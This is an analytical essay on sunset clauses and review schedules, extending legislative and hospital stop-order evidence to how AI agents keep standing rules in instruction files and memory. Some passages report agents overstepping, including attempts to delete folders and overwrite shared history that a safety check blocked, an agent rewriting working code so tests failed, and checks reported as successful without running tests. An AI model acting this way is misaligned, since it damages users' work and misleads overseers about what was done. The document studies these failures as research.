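The renewal rate, the share of expiring rules that get renewed, is the easiest thing to count in a sunset scheme. It is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers examined the rules, because it also depends on how many rules were outdated.

Suppose two reviewers each review 100 rules. The careful one ends 80% of stale rules, those whose reasons no longer apply, and mistakenly ends 2% of sound ones. The careless one ends 4% of all rules at random.

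| Reviewer | Stale rules at the start | Rules renewed | Stale rules still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 15 | about 86 | 3 |
| Careful | 2 | about 96 | fewer than 1 |
| Careless | 15 | 96 | about 14 |
| Careless | 2 | 96 | about 2 |

A renewal rate of 96% could therefore come from a careful reviewer with a clean list or a careless reviewer with any list. The careful reviewer's rate will also rise after the first round. If the 86 surviving rules came up again with nothing else changed, the same reviewer would renew about 95% of them, and an outsider might conclude that the reviews had become more lenient. The 16% of Texas reviews that ended an agency could likewise reflect careful reviews of mostly sound agencies or lenient reviews of worse ones.

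A low renewal rate is no better as evidence. Most of the Knesset's temporary laws expired, with only a weak link to any evaluation.

In the second row, the careful reviewer ends between three and four rules, about two of which are still useful. When a list has few stale rules, careful review removes more of the useful rules than the stale ones, which could do harm if the useful ones are protective.

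### Signs of a real review

Amendments at renewal are the most visible sign of reconsideration. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 changed the rules on FBI searches, whereas the Australian employment minister remade the maritime safety code without changing its content. But a reviewer can study a rule closely and find nothing to fix, and a drafter can tidy a rule's wording without asking whether anyone needs the rule. Amendments are better evidence of reconsideration when they respond to something that happened while the rule was in force.

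The evidence in the renewal file is harder to fake. A real review should include facts that did not exist at the last renewal, such as how often officials used the power and what went wrong. The annual notices continuing the Iran emergency fail this test because they are nearly identical.

The time spent on a review is useful mainly for ruling out real reconsideration, as with Alabama's hurried votes. A committee can spend a whole afternoon on a hearing without anyone changing their mind, so a long review is weak evidence of reconsideration.

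When one person recommends and another decides, the share of recommendations rejected is also informative. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Those decisions may then legally count as made without human involvement.

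The regulator was right to require both conditions. Someone checking a very accurate system should agree with it nearly every time, so agreement alone doesn't show whether they checked. The regulator also said that reviewers need the authority to overrule the system and confidence that they won't be punished for it. Seven years later, a draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) still cited evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

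### Planting stale rules

These signs are all indirect. A more direct test is to slip rules known to be stale into the list and count how many the reviewer catches.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has tried something close to this with invented people instead of rules. Its investigators enrolled fictitious applicants in subsidized health insurance through the federal marketplace. GAO found that the marketplace automatically re-enrolled all 11 for 2015. The marketplace later ended coverage for six of them, but cited new applications that GAO had never made. Fox Business' *APNewsBreak* reported that GAO got five of the six reinstated by supplying more false information, and that their subsidies went up.

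Those six terminations would count as detections in a simple tally, although the marketplace apparently had not realized that the people were fictitious. A good test therefore has to record the reviewer's reason for each decision. The samples were also small, and GAO said the results of a later round with 15 fictitious applications were illustrative and could not be generalized to all enrollees.

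Planting stale rules among the real ones up for renewal is still only a proposal, but a few planted rules could be enough to distinguish two reviewers with identical renewal rates. With five planted rules, the careful reviewer in the example would catch at least two about 99% of the time, while the careless reviewer would do so less than 2% of the time.

The result depends on how realistic the planted rules are. An instruction about a supplier that closed years ago is easy to spot, so a test full of such rules would overstate how carefully the reviewer works. The test should also include some sound rules, because a reviewer who deletes everything would catch every stale one. The planted rules must never take effect, or an AI agent could act on a fake spending permission that a reviewer carelessly renewed.

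### What a later review can add

Even a careful reviewer can add little if nothing has changed since the rule was made. Gersen argues that the main benefit of temporary laws is the information legislators gain while the laws are in force. When they decide a second time, they know at least as much as they did the first time, and usually more. They may also be calmer, because people tend to overestimate new or vivid dangers, and some of that distortion fades before the renewal vote.

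By this argument, an expiry date is most useful when the original decision was uncertain. If the original decision was probably right, renewal takes a second round of effort and gives opponents a chance to end a good law, and legislators learn little from it.

The argument also assumes that legislators use what they have learned. Alexander Hamilton expected them to. He defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding by arguing that it would oblige Congress to deliberate on whether to keep an army and then vote "in the face of their constituents." Gersen is more cautious, and accepts that better information may not matter much if legislators give temporary measures little attention because they are temporary. Kysar (2011), another legal scholar, denies that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information.

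Renewal procedures differ in how much new information they require. Texas legislators get a new staff report before each deadline, while the National Emergencies Act requires only a notice from the president. Decision-makers seem to get new information when someone has the job of collecting it, and the expiry date mostly determines when that person has to finish.

### Bargaining over tomorrow's default

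A second argument for expiry, which doesn't depend on information, comes from *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011). In its model, two players must both agree to change a policy. Circumstances shift from one period to the next, but the policy they choose stays in place until they agree on another, so each vote settles both today's policy and tomorrow's default.

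Their main example is public spending, illustrated here with made-up numbers. In a recession, extra spending is worth 6 points to the liberals and 2 to the conservatives. In each normal year afterwards, the liberals gain 3 points from it and the conservatives lose 3. If the increase is permanent, the conservatives expect the liberals to block any later cut. They would gain 2 points now and lose 6 over the next two normal years, so they vote against a measure that both parties want today. If the increase expires after one year, the conservatives vote for it, because they gain their 2 points and can then refuse to renew it.

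Expiry works here because it fixes the default. Today's deal no longer determines where the next negotiation starts, so both sides can vote for what they want now.

In one numerical example from the model, the players' actual preferences conflict 34% of the time, but they vote on opposite sides 77% of the time. With a fixed default, they would oppose each other only 34% of the time. Solving the model's equations again with the same inputs gives about 86% instead of 77%, so the printed figure is probably too low, but both are well above 34%. The gap is so wide because the players make each other more obstructive. A player who expects the other to block future changes has more reason to defend a favourable default.

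The published article, Dziuda and Loeper (2016), adds that even players with very similar preferences can reach complete gridlock if they care enough about the future. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2018) models lawmaking and finds that the polarizing effect grows as an institution requires more consensus.

The argument is weaker when conditions last a long time, because a fixed default can then be the wrong one. In some of the 2011 examples with persistent conditions, ordinary continuing policies did slightly better because the players could agree on a suitable policy and leave it alone. The argument also depends on every change automatically including an expiry clause. If the players negotiate over whether to include one, they may fight about that instead.

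The bias disappears when a single player decides, since that player can always reverse the choice later. This is the model's most important limitation for AI agents, because it leaves a user with a personal assistant no reason to set expiry dates. The model could apply to a company where both the legal and purchasing departments must approve changes. The lawyers might refuse a higher spending limit for the busy season if they expect purchasing to block any later reduction, but accept one that ends in January.

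Nobody in the model forgets a rule or renews it unread, so the model cannot explain routine renewal. It does give another reason to distrust renewal rates, because legislators voting on renewal are also voting on what happens if the law expires. The central claim of *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* is that renewal depends on how acceptable key legislators find the underlying permanent policy, not on the temporary policy itself. A mediocre law can win renewal every time if the alternative is worse. British members of Parliament faced this choice in their all-or-nothing votes on the Coronavirus Act.

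### Renewing a measure because it already exists

Legislatures don't assign expiry dates to laws at random, so the randomized evidence has to come from elsewhere. In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,206 Jewish Israelis about a policy allowing physical measures in the interrogation of terrorism suspects. They told some randomly chosen respondents that the policy was new, and others that it had already been in force for between six months and five years.

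In a survey, 59.2% of people who thought a policy was new approved it, while 74.8% of those who thought it already existed would extend it. The survey gave no information about whether the policy had worked, so nearly 16 percentage points of support came from its existence alone. The effect was about the same whether the policy had been in force for six months or five years.

Some respondents may have reasonably assumed that a failed policy would not have survived. They were also members of the public answering a questionnaire about one unusually harsh measure, and legislators with a file on the measure might do better. Still, this is a small-scale example of routine renewal, since people became more willing to keep a policy without learning anything about its results.

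The experiment also suggests a way to measure the habit. An organisation could show half its reviewers a rule as one due for renewal and the other half the same rule as a new proposal. If the first group approved it much more often, those reviewers would be relying partly on the rule's age where they should rely on evidence. This method is also a proposal, and a single user would not have enough reviewers for a fair comparison.

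### Stop orders for catheters

Hospitals have tested expiry on real decisions. An *automatic stop order* ends a treatment at a set time, or when the patient no longer meets certain criteria, unless a clinician decides to continue it. Doctors may forget that a patient still has a urinary catheter, and one left in too long can cause an infection.

Three hospitals in Ontario ran a randomized trial with 692 patients who had received a catheter within the previous 48 hours. One group received usual care. The other group had a prewritten order to remove the catheter from any patient who did not meet specified criteria for keeping it. The order was a conditional sunset based on medical need.

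Patients with stop orders had, on average, 1.69 fewer days of inappropriate catheter use (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.15) and 1.34 fewer days of catheter use overall (0.64 to 2.05). Overall use fell by no more than inappropriate use did, which suggests that the orders mostly led to the removal of catheters patients did not need.

The benefit to patients was less clear. Among patients with stop orders, 19.0% developed a urinary infection, compared with 20.2% under usual care, a difference well within chance. Staff reinserted a catheter in 8.6% of patients with stop orders, compared with 7.0% of the others. That difference could also be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.

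A wider body of research looks more favourable. *Systematic review and meta-analysis* (2010) combined 14 studies of catheter reminders and stop orders, and found infections 52% lower with no meaningful rise in reinsertions. But it included non-randomized studies, so other improvements in the same hospitals may account for some of the drop. *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*, which is American guidance, still lists stop orders as an option for hospitals.

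Catheter reminders and stop orders are the closest medical parallels to review clauses and sunset clauses. In the meta-analysis, only stop orders shortened the time patients kept their catheters by a statistically significant amount. The estimated reduction was larger for reminders but much less certain, so these studies do not establish that forcing an end works better than prompting a review.

### Stop orders that interrupt needed treatment

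Antibiotics are a harder case because stopping too early can leave an infection untreated. Public Health Ontario notes that staff may miss a stop order's warning, so that a patient loses a drug they still need. It also notes that a doctor who does not know the patient may reorder the drug without reassessing it. The same policy can therefore cause both an unwanted lapse and a routine renewal.

Three academic hospitals ended their seven-day stop orders in 2017, and *Impact of Removal of Automatic 7-Day Stop Orders for Inpatient Antimicrobials* (2020) compared the periods before and after. Reviewers read the charts of 150 patients from each period. Nine patients under the stop orders missed a total of 17 days of treatment by mistake, even though the hospitals had an electronic dashboard for catching missed doses, while no patients in the later group did. Antibiotic use rose by about 6% after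 the change, although the immediate rise was not statistically significant.

Better warnings help, but only partly. In *Assessing an intervention to improve the safety of automatic stop orders* (2020), Dutcher, Yeager and colleagues describe a program in which pharmacists followed up on expiring orders. Missed doses of one common preventive antibiotic fell from 8.4% to 6.2%. The pharmacists intervened 401 times in about a year, and doctors reordered the drug in 295 of those cases. If the reorders were justified, patients still needed the drug in most of the cases.

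A Canadian teaching hospital inadvertently tested the effect of term length. In 2000, it dropped its seven-day stop order because doctors were renewing drugs late. Engels, Evans and McKenna (2004), in *Effect on Duration of Antimicrobial Therapy*, found that the share of antibiotic courses lasting more than eight days then rose from 11.8% to 17.2%. The hospital responded with a five-day limit, but the share fell only to 15.6%.

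The shorter term may have ended too early. Warnings went out a day or two before the deadline, when doctors often lacked the confidence to change the treatment, and some may have ordered a longer course to avoid another reminder. The hospital was also short of pharmacists, and the researchers did not read patients' records, so the five-day limit may not fully explain the results. The researchers still recommended removing the limit.

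Engels and colleagues also cite a hospital that traced six treatment failures in one year to antibiotics that nobody had reordered. The missed doses may have contributed to one death. In five of the six cases, staff had not attached the stop notice to the doctor's orders.

Stop dates sometimes make no difference. ContagionLive's *Mandatory stop dates indication documentation do not impact length of antibiotic therapy* describes a comparison of pneumonia patients before and after a hospital began requiring stop dates for antibiotics. The median course was 4.4 days before the policy and 4.5 days after, with no sign of harm. There was probably little excess treatment to remove.

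### How far the hospital results apply to other rules

The catheter trial is good evidence that expiry can remove things people have merely forgotten, without anyone having to campaign against them. A forgotten permission for an AI agent is similar, because if it expires by mistake, the agent can ask for it again, much as a nurse can reinsert a catheter, though reinsertion may be unpleasant for the patient.

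Antibiotics are closer to protective rules, because the danger is a gap in protection. The studies suggest that even trained staff with dashboards and pharmacists let some needed orders lapse. People managing an AI agent's rules in their spare time could easily do worse, so a protective rule probably should not end just because somebody missed a notice.

The hospital rates do not carry over to AI standing rules. Hospital staff see their patients every day and can judge a catheter against written criteria, while the reason for an old AI instruction may be known only to someone who has left. A patient who misses an antibiotic may also develop a fever within days, whereas an AI agent that has lost a protective rule may behave normally for months, until it encounters the situation the rule was for.

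## How AI agents keep standing rules and how the rules go out of date

A language model does not carry information from one conversation to the next, so a principal's standing rule lasts only if software stores it, as text or as a setting, and gives it to the model again. When a later task begins, the software loads the stored text or searches it for parts that look relevant. The model then has to work out how the rule applies to the task and act on it, and it can fail at either step.

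The rule against changing the payments folder could fail at any of these steps. The team might mention it only in a chat that the software later shortens. If two files hold copies, someone might update only one. A search might miss the rule because the new task mentions the checkout page but not "payments". The model might interpret the rule as not covering the new provider's code. Or every step might work, and the agent would follow a rule that should have ended in March.

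### Rules that disappear without a decision

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many agents replace the earlier part of a conversation with a summary as it approaches the limit. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, for example, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent called Qwen Code with a setting that compresses the conversation once it fills 60% of the available space. If the summary leaves out a rule that the user stated only in the chat, the rule lapses without anyone deciding to end it, and the user may get no notice. The summary is meant to help the agent continue its current task, so it could easily omit a prohibition that has not come up yet.

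Overwriting saved memories carries a similar risk. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested a method in which a model rewrote old memories whenever new information arrived. That method answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, while every method that kept the old records scored at least 95%. If software overwrites a rule this way, nobody can later check what the principal first asked for.

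Models can also become less likely to follow a rule while its text is still in the conversation. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews a test called SEQUOR, in which models had to follow users' constraints over 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, compliance fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several. In an earlier test of the same kind, repeating every requirement at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points.

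Saving a rule in a file avoids much of this, because the agent rereads the file every session. The usual problem with files is that rules stay in them too long.

### Instruction files that keep growing

Software teams write standing rules for coding agents in files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 of these files. In a sample of 100 later edits, it found 78 additions of instructions and only 19 deletions.

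Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it.

Chakrabarti argues that people forget why they wrote an instruction and cannot safely remove it without knowing the reason. In the model, the chance of deletion at a given age is the chance that someone can still recover the reason, multiplied by the chance that the instruction is unnecessary. The first factor shrinks as e^(−ba), where a is the instruction's age in edits to the file. The chances of deletion over all future edits then add up to a finite total, so some instructions survive forever, however useless they become. The fitted value of b is 0.222, so the chance of recovering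 the reason halves about every three edits. At that rate, 74.5% of instructions would never be individually deleted.

Old instructions might also survive because they are good. Chakrabarti tested one version of this explanation, in which fragile instructions are deleted early, and it fitted the data worse. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. This fits the idea that they remember the reasons for their own, though they may just feel freer to delete them. Unlike an old law in Congress, an old instruction may have no supporters and be kept by people who don't know what it is for.

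Maintainers who clear out a file tend to do it all at once. About two thirds of deleted instructions were lost in edits that each removed at least three quarters of a file. The files then grew again, faster than before. Such a clear-out resembles Idaho's entire code expiring at once, and it removes useful rules along with useless ones. In a small test on 11 projects, agents met 42.1% of the project's requirements with the old file and 37.5% after the clear-out. An AI maintainer that could see reconstructed reasons for the instructions removed far fewer, reducing the average file from 111 instructions to 92, and agents then met 44.2% of the requirements. Chakrabarti still recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety-related instructions from automatic pruning.

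Limiting the size of a rule file may only move the text elsewhere. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes six weeks of one person's work with AI agents, in which every repeatable mistake led to a logged fix and often a new rule. The total rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A cap on the main file shrank that file, but rules moved into others. A manual clean-up cut the total by 32%, but it then grew 27% in three weeks.

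These files usually have no mechanism for making a line expire. In its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic asks users to review their files periodically and remove outdated or conflicting instructions, as *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) notes. This is a review clause with no date, so it is even weaker than the ten-year review duty that American agencies largely ignored.

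### Outdated instructions that agents still follow

An outdated instruction would do little harm if agents noticed it was outdated and ignored it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small software projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and the existing code used another. For example, a file might require one error message format after the team had moved all its code to a different one. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI then added a feature to each project.

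The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu trace this to how the text reaches the model. The software presents the instruction file as an instruction, but the existing code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that a malicious web page cannot take control of an agent. The same training leads the model to rank an outdated instruction above the existing code.

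Adding one sentence that told the agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. But the file was always outdated in this experiment. A team that has just adopted a new convention may write it in the file before changing the code, and the same sentence would then lead agents to keep following the old convention. The sentence also works only for instructions that describe the code. An agent cannot tell whether "don't change the payments folder" still applies by reading the folder.

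In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took one outdated line from the instruction files of each of three active projects. Across 732 runs, they had two models fix bugs with the line unchanged, corrected or removed. One line gave a test command for a folder that the developers had since moved, and agents used the old location in 78 of the 80 runs that included the outdated line. Another line named an old code location that the tasks never required, and no agent went there.

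The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so measuring only whether they succeeded would have shown no problem. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more actions per run, a third more, with the outdated test command than with the corrected one. In 19 of its 40 runs, its first check of the repair ran no tests, and the software often reported that check as successful. No agent in the study corrected the instruction file, so every later session would be given the same outdated command.

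All three lines remained after later edits to their files, one of them after 13 edits. This supports the Australian practice of not restarting a regulation's ten-year sunset period when someone amends it.

Projects with several instruction files also have to keep them consistent. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different files in the same project. In 16.1% of the pairs, the two sections would lead an agent to behave differently. About half of all the pairs covered different parts of the project, so some of these differences may have been deliberate. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude may pick arbitrarily between two rules that conflict, so a newer rule doesn't necessarily override an older one.

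A rule's effect can also change even if nobody edits it, because agent software adds its own instructions around the user's text. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) records what five coding agents sent to their models across 1,886 releases. Most users never see this text, and the makers occasionally made concentrated changes to the parts on tool use, attribution and coding style. After an update, a user's own rule about any of these could start to conflict with the maker's instructions.

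### Memories that later events make false

Assistants also keep short notes about a user, which they search when a new request arrives. Some memory software removes or retires these notes automatically. According to Chakrabarti, MemGPT drops material when the model's working space is full, Mem0 deletes an entry when it detects a contradiction, and Zep uses timestamps to invalidate entries that newer ones have replaced. A contradiction is difficult to detect when the user never states it.

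*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or standard test, of whether AI assistants notice when something a user told them is no longer true. In one example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant planning their commute should infer it.

The benchmark has 400 such scenarios. For each one, a language model wrote a statement by an invented user and a later statement that implies the first is no longer true without saying so. Another model rejected pairs that were implausible or too obvious, and human experts reviewed and edited the rest. The researchers turned each statement into a conversation and placed both conversations in a long history of unrelated chats. In some scenarios the two statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up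 utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others a change in one fact undermines a different one, as with the leg and the commute.

Each scenario has three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds. Another assumes the old fact is true, for example by requesting a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The last asks for ordinary help, such as a commute plan for the week, and mentions neither fact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the two types of scenario.

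| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0 | 1.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 |
| LightMem (memory software, with GPT-4o mini) | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
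| CUPMem (the researchers' prototype, with GPT-4o mini) | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Another eight models and memory systems, including Llama 3.3 70B, MiniMax M2.5, Zep and Mem0, scored below 15% overall.

The models date from early 2026 or before and current ones probably do better, so the pattern in the results is more useful than the scores. Nearly every system did worst when the question was worded as if the old fact were still true. That is a bad sign for standing rules, because a user who has forgotten that something changed will phrase requests the same way.

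LightMem's errors usually began when new information arrived and the software failed to update the old memory. It retrieved the matching old memory in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update. When later questions assumed the old fact was still true, LightMem found the newer information for 77.5% of them but still answered 99% of those incorrectly.

When new information arrives, CUPMem has a model decide whether each memory that might be affected should stay active, be replaced, become stale or count as unresolved. This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro without such help was still much better at ordinary requests.

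Every scenario in the benchmark contains an outdated memory, so systems aren't penalized for being too quick to discard memories that are still valid. Some of the implied changes are also debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user has moved away, but they could be on holiday. A system that passed this test might retire a protective rule on equally weak evidence.

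### Rules that depend on a changed fact

Wang and colleagues' system, PACMI, traces the consequences of a change further. It stores memories with links that record which memories support others and which decisions used each one.

Suppose an assistant remembers that a hotel has rooms on January 10, recommends it for that reason and builds a travel plan around the recommendation. Then it learns that the hotel is sold out. In PACMI, a language model compares this news with the stored memories and marks the one about available rooms as superseded. The software then follows the links from that memory, marks the recommendation as needing verification and keeps the plan for historical questions only. A memory about a similar hotel stays active because it isn't linked to the superseded one. PACMI deletes nothing, but it ranks superseded and historical entries lower when someone asks about the present.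 Before answering, it also checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact.

On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors (99% correct) and the best competing method made 29 (90%). The difference is far too large to be chance, but following the links probably accounts for less than half of it. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, an increase that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Without the check on the question's assumptions, accuracy fell to 83%.

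The test was also lenient. Each case had only six old memories, and PACMI could give the answering model five entries, so the new fact was nearly always included anyway. More importantly, the researchers supplied the links. An ordinary assistant would have to infer that the $300 limit on packaging orders depends on a particular supplier's prices, or someone would have to write that down when setting the limit. Otherwise, the approval would stay in place after a change of supplier.

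### How many rules an agent can follow at once

Outdated rules that nobody removes can also make a model less likely to follow the ones that still matter. Kutomanov describes IFScale, a 2025 test in which models wrote a business report while following up to 500 instructions, each requiring them to include a particular word. With 500 instructions, the best of the 20 models followed 68%.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules about a piece of writing. At 80 rules, no model produced a single answer that obeyed all of them. Even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 80 right in fewer than 2% of its answers, so the models may still have followed most of the rules. But a principal with one essential rule among 80 cannot know which ones the agent will miss.

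The type of rule also seems to matter. In another study that Kutomanov reviews, models had to meet requirements on the form of an answer while working on a harder task. Compliance fell most for requirements about the end of the answer and hardly at all for prohibitions. This is mildly reassuring for protective rules, although avoiding a word is very different from refusing to touch a folder.

Results from coding agents are less clear. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions which found that an instruction file's length, order and internal conflicts had no statistically significant effect on how well agents followed it. This may be because a coding task involves only a few lines of the file, whereas the writing tests apply every rule to every answer. So the evidence that long lists weaken each rule is good when all the rules apply together, but much weaker when most of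 them are irrelevant to any given task.

### What deleting an old instruction would cost

On average, whole instruction files make little difference to whether a coding agent succeeds. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such files. The files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be chance, and made the agents take more steps. Files the agents wrote themselves added 20% or more to the cost and did not improve success.

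*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, but with only 17 tasks, the study had little chance of detecting a modest one. One project's file did seem to save time by warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With that file loaded, Claude ran the full set less often and finished in about a quarter less time.

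These results suggest that losing a typical line would do little damage, but correcting an outdated line can be better than deleting it. When Mehtiyev and colleagues removed the outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed as many actions as it had with the wrong command, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Only the corrected line saved work. In a case like this, an expiry date would help only if it prompted somebody to fix the line instead of simply deleting it.

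The experiments also measure task success, which is the wrong measure for a protective rule. A ban on changing the payments folder is worth having if it prevents one bad change a year, even if it never helps an agent fix a bug.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tried to find out which rules were still needed by replaying five past mistakes with and without the fixes that followed them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks, and in three of them the mistake did not recur even without the fix. Newer models may therefore make some old rules unnecessary. One of the three fixes was a check that blocks destructive commands. In everyday use, it had blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite a project's shared history. Judged only by the replays, the check could have seemed obsolete, because in six replays, three of them without the check, the agent never attempted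 the command that had once wiped out unsaved notes.

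## Choosing how long a rule should last

Thomas Jefferson thought he could calculate how long a law should last, and in a 1789 letter to James Madison he proposed 19 years for every law.

### Jefferson's 19 years

Jefferson started from the French naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people had died. He imagined a country where that many people were born every year and lived to the ages in the table. It would always have 617,703 inhabitants, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead 18 years and 8 months later, which he rounded up to 19 years.

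Jefferson concluded that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because by then most adults would have had no say in it. Enforcing one for longer, he wrote, was "an act of force, and not of right." He applied the same limit to public debts and suggested 19 years instead of 14 for copyrights.

Jefferson's method is based on consent. The term depends only on how fast voters die, so a tariff and a law against murder get the same one. The method would suit a shared instruction file better than a personal note. A software team that loses a fifth of its members each year replaces half of them in about three years, and by Jefferson's reasoning it should then agree on its AI agent's rules again. But the old rules might all still be useful, or might have gone out of date within a month.

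Madison's reply of February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, praised Jefferson's idea but argued against most of it. A constitution that ended on a fixed date could leave the country without a government. Some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, benefit people not yet born, who can fairly help repay them. If ordinary laws expired before anyone renewed them, most property rights would disappear. Property would lose value as the laws neared their expiry date, and people would have less reason to do steady, long-term work.

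Jefferson's best argument was that the obstacles to passing a law make repeal unreliable. Madison replied that the same obstacles make renewal unreliable, so a country could lose laws it needed. He preferred to assume that people agreed to an existing law until they explicitly objected, though he thought Jefferson's principle useful in particular cases.

Madison was describing the harm caused by a lapse, which Jefferson did not include in his calculation. Neither Jefferson's 19 years nor Australia's ten is based on how quickly laws go out of date. Australian officials chose ten years mainly to limit the workload.

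### A formula for the interval

A stale standing rule can be as hard to notice as a broken standby generator. If a hospital's generator breaks, nobody will know until someone tests it or the power goes out. Engineers face a similar choice when they decide how often to test it. More frequent tests cost more money but reveal a failure sooner.

Suppose the principal reviews a rule every *T* days, and each review takes an amount of effort *c*, mostly somebody's time. A sound rule goes stale at a rate of λ per day, so λ = 1/365 means it lasts a year on average. Once stale, it does an amount of harm *d* per day until the principal catches it in a review.

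The reviews cost *c*/*T* per day. The chance that the rule goes stale between two reviews is about λ*T*. On average this happens halfway through the interval, so the stale rule stays in force for *T*/2 days and costs *dT*/2. Multiplying this by λ*T* gives the expected loss per interval, and dividing by *T* gives the loss per day. The total is:

cost per day ≈ *c*/*T* + λ*dT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −*c*/*T*² + λ*d*/2, equals zero:

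*T* = √(2*c*/λ*d*)

*Inspection Policies*, a chapter on reliability mathematics, derives this formula and notes that it has the same form as a classic rule for how often to reorder stock. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) re-derives a 1974 version for how often a large computer should save its work. It adds that if errors take a very long time to detect, the best interval is at least as long as that delay. Similarly, a manager who sees a supplier's prices only once a quarter would probably learn little from weekly reviews.

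Suppose a rule goes stale after a year on average and costs 50 cents to review. If the stale rule costs 10 cents a day, perhaps because the agent takes an unnecessary step, the best interval between reviews is about 60 days. If it costs $5 a day, the best interval is about 9 days. The 60-day schedule costs about $6 a year, half for reviews and half for stale days. Without reviews, the rule would eventually cost 10 cents every day, or $36.50 a year.

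These inputs are invented because there is no good measurement of how quickly the rules people give to AI agents go stale. Rough guesses do little damage, though. Because of the square root, an estimate of *d* that is four times too high only halves the interval, and one that is four times too low only doubles it. Either error raises the total cost by 25%. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) similarly gives an example in which the worst of three simpler inspection schedules costs less than half a percent more than the optimal one.

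The formula needs λ*T* to be well below 1, because a rule that is already stale can't go stale again. With 60-day reviews, λ*T* is 0.16 and the exact equation gives 64 days, so the error is harmless. *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals* (Leung, 2005) includes an extreme case, a machine that fails about every 100 days and costs $90,000 to inspect. The square-root formula gives an interval of 138 days, but the right one is about 468.

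A constant λ is another simplification. *Inspection Policies* gives a more general version, in which the interval between reviews at any time depends on the square root of the current failure rate. If a rule is four times as likely to go stale in its first few months as later, it needs review twice as often during those months. That would justify a short first term and longer ones afterwards, much as Colorado gives new agencies ten years and re-established ones up to fifteen.

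### Cheaper reviews and shorter terms

The formula also implies that terms should shorten as reviews take fewer resources, which is happening with the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025), the industry body that sets the rules for certificates, voted to shorten their maximum lifetime in stages. It also voted to cut how long an issuer can rely on a check of who controls a web address, from 398 days to 10. According to Hicks's *47 day certificates*, the maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

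According to DigiCert, a company that issues certificates, Apple argued for shortening the term from 398 days to 47 because the information in a certificate becomes less trustworthy with time, and because website owners practically have to automate renewal anyway. The new term is shorter by a factor of about 8.5. If nothing else had changed, the formula would justify this only if renewal had become about 72 times cheaper, which seems plausible where a program has replaced a person.

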